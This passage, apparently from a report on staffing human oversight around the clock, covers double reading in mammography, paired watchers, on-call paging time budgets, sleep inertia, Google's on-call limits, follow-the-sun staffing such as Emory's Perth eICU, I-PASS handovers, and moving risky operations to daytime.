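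A second reader catches some cancers the first misses, but fewer than if their misses were independent. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, which covered 28,636 women, single reading caught 87.8% of cancers and double reading caught 94.8%. Two readers who each caught 87.8% and whose misses were independent would together catch 98.5%. Some cancers are probably hard for everybody to see, and the process for settling disagreements may also overrule a reader who was right. Double reading found 148 cancers instead of 137, and the difference in detection rate per woman screened could have been due to chance. Cooper and colleagues add that the extra cancers tend to be smaller and less aggressive, and some might never have caused harm, so doctors still debate the value of double reading.

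In the English data, some second readers could see the first reader's decision and others couldn't. When the first reader wanted more tests for a woman at her first screening, second readers agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader had not asked for tests, second readers asked for them in about 2.3% of cases either way, so there was no sign that seeing a colleague's all-clear made them search less carefully. They did seem to copy some requests for tests, and because the two readers then agreed, an unnecessary request was less likely to reach a third reader.

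Overall detection was about the same whether or not the second reader could see the first decision. In a Dutch programme that didn't send disagreements to a third reader, sensitivity was 83% when the first decision was hidden and 76% when it was visible, but hidden decisions also came with more biopsies of harmless tissue. Neither comparison was randomised, and centres that hide decisions may differ in other ways.

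Several differences probably explain why mammogram readers did better than the people in the simulated plant. A reader must record a decision about every woman, and the image stays in view until the reader does. In the simulated plant, a diagnosis disappeared after five seconds if nobody checked it, and skipping the check left more time for other work, such as changing coolant. Mammogram readers have no such competing work. Screening programmes can also hold readers individually responsible, and *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* describes Dutch plans to record each reader's scores automatically and monitor their performance.

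However, watchers may not need individual feedback to keep up their effort. In Cymek's 2024 study, pairs who couldn't see each other's marks worked as hard as people on their own, even though they knew that only their combined result would count. Requiring a separate decision on every item seems to have been enough, at least for an hour.

### Setting up a pair

An employer with two people on duty first has to decide whether they should watch together or take turns. Suppose a fresh watcher catches 80% of problems and her performance declines as in the earlier rotation example. If Ana and Ben alternate half-hour watches, whoever is watching catches about 75% on average. If both watch for two hours without a break, each averages about 71%. Together they would catch 92% if they worked independently, but only 78% if sharing the watch cut each person's detection rate by a quarter. After those two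 hours, they would have six hours of the shift left.

Taking turns is therefore safer for most posts with two people. Having two people watch together and still get breaks takes at least three people on duty, or 15.75 employees around the clock. Where a post justifies this staffing, the employer should try to keep the two watchers' judgements separate. In an approval queue, the second reviewer can receive the request without seeing the first reviewer's answer, and a third person can settle disagreements. Every 15 minutes, two operators at a screen could each write down whether the process looks normal before they compare notes.

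Each watcher also needs to know how well she is doing. Practice problems can show this if the system records who caught each one and the other watcher can't hear the answer. The circuit-board experiment suggests that scoring how long somebody looked is not enough. An employer might also let the second watcher see some of the first one's misses. Cymek describes a study of document checking in which people loafed after a highly reliable colleague but not after a less reliable one.

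Giving the two people distinct duties also prevents loafing, but it reduces double-checking. If Ana watches the pressures and Ben watches the flows, neither can leave the work to the other, but nobody will catch a pressure problem that Ana misses. A compromise is for each to be responsible for one set of readings and make a recorded check of the other's at fixed times.

Staggered starts can make it less likely that both watchers are at their worst together. The employer could change one person every four hours, at 7 p.m., 11 p.m., 3 a.m. and so on, instead of both every eight hours. At 3 a.m., somebody fresh would join somebody four hours into a shift. Every handover would also leave one person on duty who knew what had happened earlier. But at 3 a.m. both would still be in the circadian low. The person starting then would have to get up at about 1.30 a.m., and would be little help if she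 couldn't sleep in the evening.

The closest test of staggering comes from the same English screening programme. Under the trial protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, one reader would go through each batch forwards and the other backwards, so that they would be at their best for different women. The change had no effect. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) offer a likely reason in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*. In data from 360 readers, cancer detection did not fall over as many as 200 cases without a 20-minute break, so there were no late lapses for staggering to keep apart. These readers chose their own pace and breaks, and the trial can't show what staggering would do for two operators whose performance does decline before dawn.

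### Noticing that a colleague is asleep

A second person can be valuable at night even without catching a problem on the screen. If Ana is working alone and falls asleep for half an hour, nobody is watching during that time, but if Ben glances at her every five minutes and wakes her, the gap shrinks to about five minutes. He needs no training in the display and can spend the rest of his time on paperwork or repairs. This is the main argument for a second controller in a quiet tower at night.

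Having someone else present may also help people stay alert. *Prestaties op peil houden tijdens 'sustained operations'*, an article from the Dutch research organisation TNO, reports that people working around the clock performed better with somebody present than alone. This seems to conflict with the experiment in which tired students did worse in groups. A likely explanation is that company helps people who remain responsible for their own work, but pooling their results lets them loaf.

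An employer who can't afford two watchers might still put someone with a different job in the control room between 2 and 6 a.m. to notice if the watcher falls asleep. A colleague who checks the same alerts from another building can catch the watcher's mistakes but may not realise that she has fallen asleep. The system could ask her to press a button every few minutes and call the colleague if she doesn't. Pressing it would show that she was awake, but not that she was taking in what was on the screen.

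## Can overseers sleep and be paged?

Overseers can sleep at night if the system detects its own problems and the harm develops slowly enough for a person to wake, work out what is happening and act. Many systems meet only one of these conditions. A slow leak that no sensor measures may leave hours to respond, but no alarm will page anyone. An AI agent that deletes a database may set off an alarm at once, but the data will be gone before anyone can respond.

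Putting overseers on call is cheaper than continuous watch. Keeping someone awake at one post around the clock takes more than five employees, whereas an engineer on call can work normal days and sleep through most nights. But while the engineer is asleep, nobody will catch a problem that only a person would notice. Suppose a plant has 20 serious faults a year, its alarms catch 18, and an operator awake at the screen would notice one of the other two from an odd trend on a graph. If she were on call at home instead, the number of unnoticed faults would rise from one to two.

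The alarm system can also fail, and an overseer who is off site can't tell this from a night without incidents. A second monitor on separate equipment can guard against this by checking for a signal from the alarm system every minute and paging someone when the signal stops.

### A budget in minutes

An employer can check whether the harm is slow enough by adding up minutes. If H is the time from the start of a fault until it does harm, being on call is fast enough only when

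D + A + L + O + E < H

Here D is the time the system takes to detect the fault and send a page, A is the time until an overseer answers, and L is the time she needs to log in or travel. O is the time she needs to understand the situation and decide what to do, and E is the time her action takes to work.

Suppose the cooling on a chemical tank fails at 3.30 a.m. and the pressure will become dangerous at 4.20, so H is 50 minutes. The system pages Ana first and Ben five minutes later if she hasn't answered. Both can control the tank from a laptop at home.

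| Step | Ana answers | Ana misses the page |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling fails | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| System detects the fault and pages Ana | 3.40 | 3.40 |
| System pages Ben | – | 3.45 |
| Somebody answers | 3.42 | 3.47 |
| Logged in | 3.47 | 3.52 |
| Decision made | 4.02 | 4.07 |
| Pressure under control | 4.12 | 4.17 |

An employer who planned from the middle column would expect eight minutes to spare, but one missed page leaves only three. If Ben misses his page too and the system tries a third person at 3.50, the pressure comes under control at 4.22, two minutes too late.

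The plan would also fail if somebody had to close a valve by hand. Ana lives 45 minutes away, so she would arrive at 4.27 at the earliest, after driving half asleep. An intensive-care unit makes the same calculation when deciding whether a specialist can sleep at home.

The ten minutes before the first page are often the easiest to shorten. A more sensitive alarm might have gone off at 3.35, but it would also wake people for more false alarms. Someone who has been woken by three false alarms in a month will be slower to believe the next alarm.

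### The first half hour awake

Because of sleep inertia, the table allows her 15 minutes to get her bearings and decide, which would be generous for someone already at a screen.

In 2006, Adam Wertz, Kenneth Wright and colleagues compared grogginess just after waking with the effect of staying up all night. According to CU Boulder, Wright's university, volunteers spent six nights in a laboratory, sleeping eight hours a night, then took a test just after waking in which they added random two-digit numbers. They also took the test after 26 hours awake. They did worse just after waking than after the night without sleep, according to HealthDay's *Science Probes the Awakening Brain*. *Morning grogginess worse than drinking* (2006) reports that performance was worst in the first three minutes and that the most severe effects had generally gone within ten.

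The experiment had only ten volunteers according to HealthDay, or nine according to ABC News' *Study* (2006). They had also slept a full night, whereas a page at 3.40 a.m. would reach Ana in her circadian low and possibly in deep sleep, both of which make sleep inertia worse. However, sleep inertia may impair a well-practised emergency checklist less than an unfamiliar task like adding numbers, which the experiment didn't test.

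Someone who has just woken may be able to answer the phone before they are ready to make decisions. *Morning Sleep Inertia in Alertness and Performance* describes a brain-imaging study by Balkin and colleagues in which regions such as the brainstem reactivated rapidly after waking, while activity in frontal areas that support more complex thinking kept rising for up to 15 minutes. Ana could therefore answer within two minutes and sound normal while her judgement is still impaired. Allowing her 15 minutes before she makes a decision is reasonable for a familiar fault, but half an hour would be safer for an unfamiliar one, since recovery can easily take that long.

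These results also help an employer choose between an on-call engineer and a night worker. For the first few minutes after a page, the engineer may well make worse decisions than a colleague who has been awake since the previous morning. Half an hour later, she will probably make better ones because she has slept. Faults that must be handled within two minutes therefore require the tired worker who is already there, but when there are two hours to respond, the on-call engineer may be the better choice even if the employer can easily afford night staff.

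### Sleeping with the phone on

People on call seem to sleep slightly worse even if the phone never rings. In 1988, Torsvall and Åkerstedt recorded the brain waves of five ship engineers as they slept. On nights when machinery alarms could wake them, the engineers slept less, had less deep sleep and were sleepier the next day, according to the scheduling company Soon's *Does Being On Call Cost You Sleep Even When Nobody Calls?* (2026). Two alarms went off, but many of the effects appeared before either one. Torsvall and Åkerstedt thought the engineers were apprehensive about being woken.

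Laboratory studies have since tested the effect of being on call without any actual calls. In *Effects of pre-sleep simulated on-call instructions on subsequent sleep*, Wuyts, De Valck and colleagues had 16 healthy sleepers spend three nights in a laboratory. When told they were on call, they took longer to fall asleep and slept for a smaller share of their time in bed, though nothing disturbed them. A later pilot study, *The Intention to React to Sounds Induces Sleep Disturbances*, also found more broken sleep after an on-call instruction, but people fell asleep as quickly as usual.

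A team in Adelaide then tried to find out which part of being on call is harmful. Sprajcer, Jay and colleagues (2020), in *Are Individuals with Low Trait Anxiety Better Suited to On-Call Work?*, describe three experiments with 70 young men in total. After a night to get used to the laboratory, each man spent one night off call and two on call. The researchers "called" him only after eight hours in bed.

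In the first experiment, *Uncertain call likelihood negatively affects sleep and next day cognitive performance* (2018), the men were told on one night that they would definitely get a call and on the other that they might. They were more anxious before bed when the call was certain, but when it was only possible they got less non-REM sleep, which includes deep sleep, and performed worse the next day. An employer who asks on-call staff how worried they feel may therefore learn little about how well they sleep.

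The second experiment varied the task the men would have to do on waking, which was either to read silently for five minutes or to give a five-minute speech in front of a researcher. These men were more anxious than those in the other two experiments, but they were just as anxious on the night off call, so the prospect of the speech can't explain the difference.

In the third, *How the likelihood of missing the alarm during an on-call shift affects...* (2018), the men expected either a siren that nobody had ever slept through or a quiet noise that others had missed. Compared with the night off call, they slept 7.9 minutes less when expecting the quiet alarm, and spent 6.2 more minutes awake after first falling asleep when expecting the siren. Sprajcer and colleagues call these differences small. The night off call always came first, which could have affected the comparison.

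Ben loses much more than eight minutes in the example above, because he is up for at least half an hour and then has to fall asleep again. Surveys include nights like his, and they show worse sleep. *The Cost of Inadequate Sleep among On-Call Workers in Australia* found that 80% of 211 on-call workers regularly slept less than seven hours when on call, compared with 66% on workdays. UK medical trainees in *On-call work schedules, sleep knowledge, and sleep quality in medical trainees* (2026) also reported shorter sleep and more trouble falling asleep during on-call periods. Reducing the number of calls would probably improve sleep far more than reassuring people about them.

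Some of the worry is easy to remove, however. One firefighter, after a week without a call, told researchers that "you really start to think is your pager working?" A test page at 9 p.m. would show him whether it was. Sprajcer and colleagues also suggest having two ways to reach each worker, such as a phone and a separate pager.

Home may not be the best place to sleep either. *On-call work and health* (Nicol and Botterill, 2004) describes a study of 198 American train engineers who, when on call, slept less at home than at railway lodgings. The researchers attributed this to the presence of family. A quiet bedroom at the plant might therefore help Ana sleep, and it would cut her 45-minute journey to a short walk.

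### How Google limits on-call work

Google's site reliability engineers keep services such as Search and Gmail running. Google's *Being On-Call* gives their typical response times as 5 minutes for urgent services and 30 minutes for others. Many teams have a primary engineer, who gets the page, and a secondary, who in some teams gets it if the primary doesn't answer.

The response times come from a downtime budget like the one for the tank. A service that must be available 99.99% of the time can be down for about 13 minutes a quarter, so Google concludes that engineers must react within minutes. If the primary engineer misses a page at night, and the secondary takes over after five minutes and needs five more to respond, three minutes are left for the repair, and the secondary has just woken up. A team with that target needs either automatic recovery or someone awake, and Google prefers to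 split large teams between two sites to avoid night shifts.

Google bases its team sizes on a limit on how much time an engineer can spend on call. With two people on call at all times and a limit of 25% each, a single-site team needs 2 / 0.25 = 8 engineers, each on call for one week in four. On-call duty takes at most a quarter of their time, the equivalent of two full-time engineers. Keeping two people awake around the clock takes 10.5 employees, at 5.25 for each staffed post.

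An employer with four engineers can't meet the limit, because each would be on call every second week. An engineer writes in a USENIX article that Google's minimum team size often led to one team covering several services, sometimes so different that engineers struggled to remember how they all worked. That is harder still for someone who has just woken up. In very large teams, people get out of practice, so Google wants every engineer on call at least once or twice a quarter.

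The best-known rule is a maximum of two incidents per 12-hour shift. Alerts that share a cause count as one incident. Google estimates that each incident takes an average of six hours, including follow-up work such as fixing bugs and writing a review, so two fill the shift. In Google's *On-Call Rotations with Andrew Widdowson (APW)*, Widdowson calls the cap a "fatigue limit", but it is based on workload, so an engineer paged at 1 a.m. and 4 a.m. is within the limit despite having hardly slept.

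Google also expects the median shift to have no incidents, which is more useful for protecting sleep but still allows a lot of disturbance. If incidents arrive at random, the median can be zero with an average of up to about 0.7 incidents per shift, and at that rate an engineer would have an incident on half her shifts. An employer should set a separate limit on the share of nights with a call for people who are supposed to sleep.

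Google compensates out-of-hours work with time off or cash, and caps the total at a proportion of salary so that nobody takes on too much. Time off is better for fatigue, provided the engineer gets it the next morning rather than months later. Time off seems to be uncommon elsewhere. In the software company incident.io's survey, *Uncovering the mysteries of on-call*, only 6% of respondents received it as compensation.

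### Whom to wake, and what they may decide

Few rules on when to wake people have been tested. Bumpstead, Kovac and colleagues, in *How should we manage fatigue in on-call workers?*, collected 65 guidance documents and found that 72 of the 125 recommendations in them had no supporting evidence. They found 17 studies of such measures, mostly about limits on working hours and all but one from health care. Some of the guidance tells employers to assess the risk before waking a worker, but no study had tested whether this helps. The rules below are inferred from the time budget and the research on waking, so an employer should try them in a night drill before relying on them.

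An alert should wake Ana only if the harm would happen before morning and she could do something to prevent it. A disk that will fill up later in the week can wait until morning. Google similarly requires that engineers be able to act on every page, and tells teams to group alerts so that one incident produces about one page. If a service keeps sending too many pages, its on-call engineers can in extreme cases "give back the pager". The pages then go to the developers who built the service, who are able to fix it, until they do.

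Many remaining alerts can wait longer if the system first takes a *holding action*, an automatic step that keeps things safe until a person decides. At 3.40, when the system detects the cooling failure, the tank has 40 minutes left. If the system then cuts the flow into the tank and the pressure rises half as fast, the tank has 80 minutes, until 5 a.m., so even the third person on the list would be in time.

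The holding action has to be safe in the circumstances. Stopping is usually safe for a driverless train, but not in a tunnel full of smoke. The system should also hold when nobody answers. In the most automated version of Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, aircraft fired unless the operator objected, so a sleeping operator would not have stopped any shots.

The budget also determines how long the system should wait before it pages the next person. If it may need to try n people, the longest wait for each answer is

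t = (H − D − A − L − O − E) / (n − 1)

Without the holding action, the longest wait between pages in the tank example is (50 − 42) / (n − 1) minutes, where n is the number of people the system may need to try. That allows eight minutes before trying a second person, or four minutes between attempts if it may need a third. Both waits use all the available time, so the employer should choose a shorter one. But a one-minute timer would wake Ben whenever Ana took two minutes to find her phone, and both would soon be tired.

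A second timer should start when Ana answers, because she could press the button and fall asleep again. In the Adelaide experiment with the quiet alarm, four of the 24 men pressed their buttons during the night when no alarm had sounded. After ten minutes, the system could prompt Ana to type a line about what she has found, and page Ben if she doesn't.

For her first half hour awake, Ana should be free to slow or pause equipment on her own, since she can reverse those steps later. Anything irreversible, such as dumping a batch or deleting data, should need a second person, Ben, who looks at the readings before hearing her opinion. Ben will also be groggy if he has just woken, so the system should page him as soon as such a decision looks likely. The employer should write down exceptions in advance for faults where waiting for Ben would do more damage than a wrong decision.

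A second opinion also protects against a temptation that Google describes. When an alert pages an engineer for the fourth time in a week and the first three had the same outside cause, she will want to assume that this one does too, especially at 3.50 a.m.

Somebody else should do Ana's work the next morning. If she was up from 3.40 to 5.30 and is due at the plant at 8, she has time for perhaps another hour of sleep before the journey. The employer should name her replacement when it writes the roster, because at 6 a.m. it will be tempted to ask her to come in anyway. Ben should be first on call the following night. Replacing Ana only works if her replacement has time for the extra work. Bumpstead and colleagues found that limits on on-call hours generally reduced fatigue but often increased workload. In one hospital study, each additional patient reduced the on-call doctor's sleep by about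 38 minutes.

People on call can be woken so often that they are effectively working a night shift, even if the roster hasn't changed. The 32 doctors in *The measurement of mental fatigue following an overnight on-call duty among doctors* slept an average of 2.2 hours on call, compared with their usual 6.7. An employer should therefore log every page that wakes someone and set a limit in advance on disturbed nights, perhaps one in four over a month. If that limit is exceeded, the employer should put someone on shift for those eight hours a night, which takes 1.75 employees, so that the engineers can sleep.

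## Can another time zone take the night watch?

Another time zone can take the night watch if the employer has a capable team there working in its own daytime. This arrangement, called *follow-the-sun staffing*, spares people both night shifts and night-time pages, but it requires people who may never have met to hand over information every day.

### How far apart do the sites need to be?

Three sites eight hours apart can cover the full day, with each working eight daytime hours. In winter, London, San Francisco and Singapore fit exactly, because each office can start at 9 a.m. as the one before it finishes at 5 p.m. In summer, London and San Francisco put their clocks forward and Singapore doesn't, which leaves an hour uncovered unless somebody in Singapore starts at 8 a.m.

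Two sites usually leave a longer gap. If each works from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. local time and they are d hours apart, counting the shorter way round the clock, 12 − d hours each day remain uncovered.

| Sites | Hours apart | Hours uncovered | When the gap falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| London and New York | 5 | 7 | 7 p.m. to 2 a.m. in New York |
| Manila and California, winter | 8 | 4 | 7 to 11 p.m. in Manila |
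| Manila and California, summer | 9 | 3 | 7 to 10 p.m. in Manila |
| Perth and Atlanta, northern summer | 12 | 0 | – |

The gap always begins in the evening at one of the sites, so that site can fill it by working late. London could cover 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. and New York 2 p.m. to 2 a.m., each in local time, and nobody would be on duty during the circadian low, between 2 and 6 a.m. The New York staff would still get to bed very late. If the sites are less than five hours apart, somebody has to work into the circadian low or start before 7 a.m.

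A distant site removes night work only if its staff work in their own daytime. Staff at many offshore centres work nights to match their clients' office hours. Manila can cover California's summer night, 7 p.m. to 7 a.m., by working from 10 a.m. to 10 p.m. But if the employer also moves the Californian day shift to Manila to save money, staff there must work from 10 p.m. to 10 a.m. The robotaxi company Waymo has remote staff in the Philippines, but it's impossible to tell from their location alone whether they work at night. An employer who buys oversight from abroad should ask for the roster in the staff's local time.

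### Atlanta's nights, watched from Australia

Emory Healthcare, a hospital group in Atlanta, tried this with intensive care. In its "eICU", doctors and nurses in a control room follow patients in several hospitals through monitors, records and cameras, and advise the bedside staff. Robeznieks reports in *With eICU, physicians in Australia monitor patients in Atlanta* that the eICU's doctors rotated through days, nights and weekends, and that some were beginning to burn out. Two of Emory's directors, Timothy Buchman and Cheryl Hiddleson, decided to send part of the night team to Australia.

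*Turning night into day* (Bennett, 2018) recounts how Emory chose a location. Buchman asked his staff who would like to spend a couple of months in Beijing, and nobody responded. A couple of people raised their hands for Singapore, and everyone did for Australia. Beijing and Singapore are in the same time zone as Perth, but Emory began in 2016 with a six-month pilot in Sydney, which is two or three hours ahead. In the Australian summer, covering 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. in Atlanta meant working from 11 a.m. to 11 p.m. in Sydney.

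In 2018 the programme moved to Perth, where the same shift ran from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. for most of the year. Emory University's *Emory cares for ICU patients remotely, turning 'night into day' from Australia* (2018) describes rotations of 8 to 16 weeks, usually with one doctor and one nurse on duty. The bedside teams in Atlanta remained the primary caregivers.

The move took away less night work than the programme's slogan implies. According to Bennett, the pair in Perth covered only three or four nights a week, alongside two eICU nurses in Atlanta. An Atlanta team covered the other nights. Even when the Perth pair was on duty, half of the remote team and all the bedside staff were still working at night.

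The Sydney pilot was also a study, which Emory University registered as *Turning Night Into Day*. The registration lists seven participating clinicians, out of ten planned. Researchers tested them before they left, during their stay in Australia and after they returned. The main measure was cortisol, a stress hormone, in their saliva. Other measures included sleepiness ratings, two timed puzzles, sleep, mood, heart rhythm, and the number and length of their camera sessions with patients. The registered measures did not include patient outcomes or a count of missed problems.

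Buchman nevertheless called the benefits "immense, for both provider and patient" in Emory University's announcement. None of the registered measures could have shown a benefit to patients. When the programme restarted in Perth, a full analysis was still unfinished, and the evidence Buchman gave Robeznieks was that everyone who had gone wanted to go again. The volunteers probably did feel better, but with only seven of them and no comparison group, it's impossible to separate the effect of daytime work from the effects of a free week on arrival, regular blocks of days off and a couple of months in Sydney. The case for Emory's idea rests mostly on general research on night work.

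Milad Sharifpour, a doctor speaking from Perth in Fox News' *Hospital ICUs bring daylight to night shifts*, said he got more calls because his colleagues no longer felt bad about waking somebody. An overseer in daylight may therefore think more clearly about problems and also hear about them earlier, a benefit the study didn't plan to measure.

Flying staff to another time zone is an expensive way to cover nights. The body clock shifts by roughly an hour a day, so a twelve-hour change takes longer than the week off that the pilot allowed. Clinicians also had a free week after coming home, so an eight-week rotation on those terms would mean paying for nine weeks to get seven weeks of work. Emory planned the Perth phase for two to three years, and Emory Critical Care Center's *Tele-ICU/ eICU*, which describes the service, does not mention Australia.

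### Reading scans from the other side of the world

*Teleradiology*, in which a radiologist reads scans sent from elsewhere, has used time zones in the same way. *The changing face of radiology* describes American radiologists in Sydney reading overnight scans from US emergency departments, while Australian-registered radiologists in London did the same for Australia. Everlight Radiology still advertises this arrangement to hospitals in *Australia and New Zealand's leading teleradiology provider*, offering consultants "who never work over night".

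Error rates among radiologists who work nights suggest how many errors daytime reading could prevent. *Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments* (2020) covered 10,090 abdominal and pelvic scans that 32 radiologists in advanced training read outside normal hours. Senior colleagues found clinically important errors in 2.0% of the scans read by day and 3.0% of those read at night, rising to 3.7% in the second half of a night assignment. At these rates, moving 1,000 night scans to a daytime reader would prevent about ten such errors, if the night scans were no harder to read.

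*Daytime, evening, and overnight* (2023) found smaller differences in the records of a US teleradiology company. For advanced scans, major disagreements with the hospital's final report rose from 0.15% by day to 0.23% overnight. For common scans, *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* gives rates of 0.13% and 0.14%. It also describes a study in which children's radiologists did worst from 5 to 10 p.m. All of these studies compare day with night, so they don't test whether a reader in Sydney does as well at 11 a.m. as a reader in the hospital would. A British study in AuntMinnie's *Outsourced CT reads reliable even for emergency department* (2013) is more reassuring on distance. An outside company's after-hours readers made serious misses in less than 1% of cases, slightly more often than the hospital's own team.

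Teleradiology, however, is an easy case for remote work. A scan is complete when it arrives, and the radiologist needs to know little about what happened on the ward an hour earlier. *University-Based Teleradiology in the United States* explains that the first reading is often preliminary, and a radiologist at the hospital gives the final one later. By contrast, someone who takes over a control room at 7 p.m. inherits half-finished repairs, silenced alarms and a colleague's suspicions about a pump.

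### Handing over to people in another building

Follow-the-sun staffing doesn't have to increase the number of handovers. Three sites need three a day, the same as three eight-hour shifts in one control room. But the outgoing watcher isn't in the room with her replacement, so she can't point at the screen or turn back on her way out to add something she forgot.

Handovers are risky even within one building. In *Impact of nighttime Rapid Response Team activation on outcomes of hospitalized patients*, patients who needed an emergency team were most likely to die if the call came between 6 and 7 a.m. or between 11 p.m. and midnight, when that hospital changed shifts. The handovers may not have caused the deaths, since staff may also have been slower to call for help overnight.

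The best-known attempt to improve handovers is *I-PASS*, a fixed order for passing on information about patients. Starmer and colleagues (2014) tested it among trainee doctors at nine children's hospital programmes in the United States and Canada. Each programme recorded errors for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, then recorded errors again for the same six months a year later. The doctors had a two-hour workshop, practised in simulations and got feedback from senior staff who observed them. Research nurses searched the records for errors, and two physicians classified each incident without knowing which period it came from.

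| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Errors that harmed a patient | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that no one could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Across 10,740 admissions, errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Harm that better communication couldn't have prevented hardly changed, which makes it more likely that the handovers were responsible for the improvement. The handovers took no longer than before, about two and a half minutes per patient.

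The study had no control group, though, and the nurses who looked for errors knew whether I-PASS was in use. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine programmes, although handovers improved at all of them. Medication errors, nearly half of the original total, barely changed. A later study, *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022), found better handovers for 18 months but no significant change in readmissions or the complications it tracked.

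The five parts of I-PASS translate easily to a monitoring log. Suppose London is handing a chemical plant to San Francisco.

| Part of I-PASS | What passes between the sites |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | "Tank 4 needs watching. The rest is normal." |
| Patient summary | "Its cooling pump stopped at 2.10 and 3.40 and restarted by itself." |
| Action list | "Ask maintenance at 6 whether the new part has come." |
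| Situation awareness and contingency plans | "If the pump stops again, cut the flow into the tank at once." |
| Synthesis by receiver | The San Francisco watcher repeats this in her own words and asks questions. |

The last two parts are probably the most valuable at a distance. A contingency plan saves the new watcher from waking somebody in London, and repeating the message back exposes a misunderstanding while both people are still on the line. Since the doctors in the trial talked in person, a video call is a closer match than a written note. Emory kept live video running between its two control rooms throughout the shift.

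The trial's numbers don't apply to monitoring, however, because doctors hand over patients they already know are ill, while most of a monitoring log records that nothing happened. If the staff in London haven't noticed a slow rise in pressure, a handover checklist won't help them report it. The incoming watcher should therefore look through the last eight hours of readings herself before hearing their account.

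An ongoing incident is even harder to hand over, because the facts can change during the briefing. The trial covered routine shift changes, so it didn't test whether I-PASS works in an emergency. It is safer for the outgoing team to keep the incident until it is stable, for up to perhaps two hours, while the new team takes over everything else. If the incident lasts longer than that, a named person at the next site should accept it aloud so both sites know who is in charge.

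Any of this requires the sites' hours to overlap. Three eight-hour shifts cover the day with no overlap, so each site would have to work about half an hour longer per shift. For one post, that adds 10.5 hours a week, or a third of an employee.

### What else distance makes harder

Professional licences often don't apply across borders. Emory found it simpler to send American staff to Australia than to license Australians to treat patients in Georgia, and its staff could not treat Australian patients while there. Laws and customer contracts may also forbid sending the data abroad. Buchman told Bennett that Emory's biggest technical problem was building a private connection secure enough for patient information.

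Network delay is a minor problem for most oversight. A signal would take nearly a fifth of a second to travel from Atlanta to Perth and back through a direct fibre, and real routes are slower. That delay hardly matters to someone reading an alert or telephoning a nurse, but it could matter a great deal to someone steering a machine by hand. Losing the connection is worse than delay, so the employer needs a person near the system who can take over, and a drill that tests this by unplugging the link.

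Local knowledge is hard to put in a log. The day team knows which sensor gives false readings in the rain and which contractor answers the phone. Regular staff exchanges between the sites would help, and so would having both teams practise on the same past incidents.

The distant site can also have less authority than the home site. If a watcher in Manila may raise an alert but only a manager in California may stop the process, the manager still gets called at night, and only after an extra step. Staff at the distant site should have the same power to stop the process as staff at the home site, under the same written rules, and managers should back them when a stop turns out to have been unnecessary. Otherwise they will soon learn to wait until morning in California before acting.

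### When a night shift is better

Splitting a small team across sites makes it more vulnerable to absences. One post with no relief needs 5.25 employees wherever they are, or 1.75 at each of three sites. Rounding up to two per site makes six, but if one is ill, the other person at that site has to work seven days a week. If people are away a fifth of the time, independently of one another, at least one site will have nobody available on about 12% of days. If all six worked in one place, there would be too few people to fill three shifts on only about 2% of days, because any of them could cover for any other.

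Three people at each site would be much safer, but covering one post would then take nine employees. The extra staffing shrinks as the operation grows. Five posts already need 26.25 employees, so placing nine people at each of three sites adds less than one salary. Google's limit on on-call time already requires eight engineers at a single site, which likewise makes a second site easier for a large company than for a small one.

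An organisation with one post and no office abroad will therefore usually do better with a night shift, especially if somebody has to be on site anyway to close a valve or reset a machine. It can use the savings to add a second person between 2 and 6 a.m. and to allow proper gaps between shifts.

An organization that can't find people to work nights could pay a company in another time zone that watches systems for several clients, as small hospitals do with teleradiology. The clients share the cost of the company's minimum team, but its watchers will know each client's system less well. The contract should set the watchers' working hours in their local time, how many other systems each of them watches at once, and what they may shut down without asking.

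## Should risky operations wait for daytime?

Risky operations should wait for daytime if the delay does little harm and people may have to step in when something goes wrong. Watchers are less alert at 4 a.m. than at 10 a.m. whatever their employer does, but the employer can often choose when risky work happens. Software releases, maintenance, planned surgery and automated tasks with powerful permissions, such as permission to delete data, can usually wait a few hours.

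### What moving the work gains

Suppose a company spreads its operations evenly over 24 hours, and each is equally likely to contain a fault. Its overseers miss 10% of faults by day and 20% during eight night hours. (These numbers are invented, and injury rates on night shifts suggest a smaller gap.) A third of the operations run at night, so the overseers miss 13.3% of faults overall, compared with 10% if everything ran by day.

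That would mean moving 33 operations a day. The company could get much of the gain by moving three, if it knows which operations are dangerous. Suppose the riskiest tenth of operations cause a share s of all faults, and only those move to daytime. The share of faults missed is then:

10% + (1 − s) × ⅓ × 10%

| What moves to daytime | Operations moved each day | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 13.3% |
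| Riskiest tenth, if it causes 10% of faults | 3 | 13.0% |
| Riskiest tenth, if it causes 50% of faults | 3 | 11.7% |
| Riskiest tenth, if it causes 80% of faults | 3 | 10.7% |
| Everything | 33 | 10.0% |

In the second row, the "riskiest" operations are no riskier than the rest, so moving them achieves almost nothing.

Moving every operation to daytime would also increase the daytime workload by half. The reviewer in the earlier queueing example, who got 10 alerts an hour and could handle 15 at most, would no longer keep up. If the heavier load raised the daytime miss rate from 10% to 13.3%, the whole gain would disappear. Moving only three operations would add 5% to the daytime load.

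### Surgery by the clock

Much of the evidence on timing comes from hospitals, which record when operations start and how patients fare. In 2006, Melanie Wright and colleagues published an analysis of 90,159 operations at Duke Hospital in North Carolina. According to Duke Health's *Time of Surgery Influences Rate of Adverse Health Events Due to Anesthesia*, problems were most common when surgery began between 3 and 4 p.m. The predicted chance of a problem in the largest category rose from 1% at 9 a.m. to 4.2% at 4 p.m.

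The steep rise was in a category of 1,995 events that didn't include clear errors, and about half of them were problems with pain control. Staff reported only 31 clear errors in four years, too few to compare hour by hour, so the rise doesn't mean that anaesthetists made four times as many mistakes. Late afternoon is also when the body clock dips, staff are tired from the day's work and anaesthesia teams change over. The changeover alone could matter. Boet (2020), in *Association of intraoperative anaesthesia handovers with patient morbidity and mortality*, pooled four studies and found a 40% higher risk of an adverse event when anaesthetists handed over during an operation, though the studies' results varied widely.

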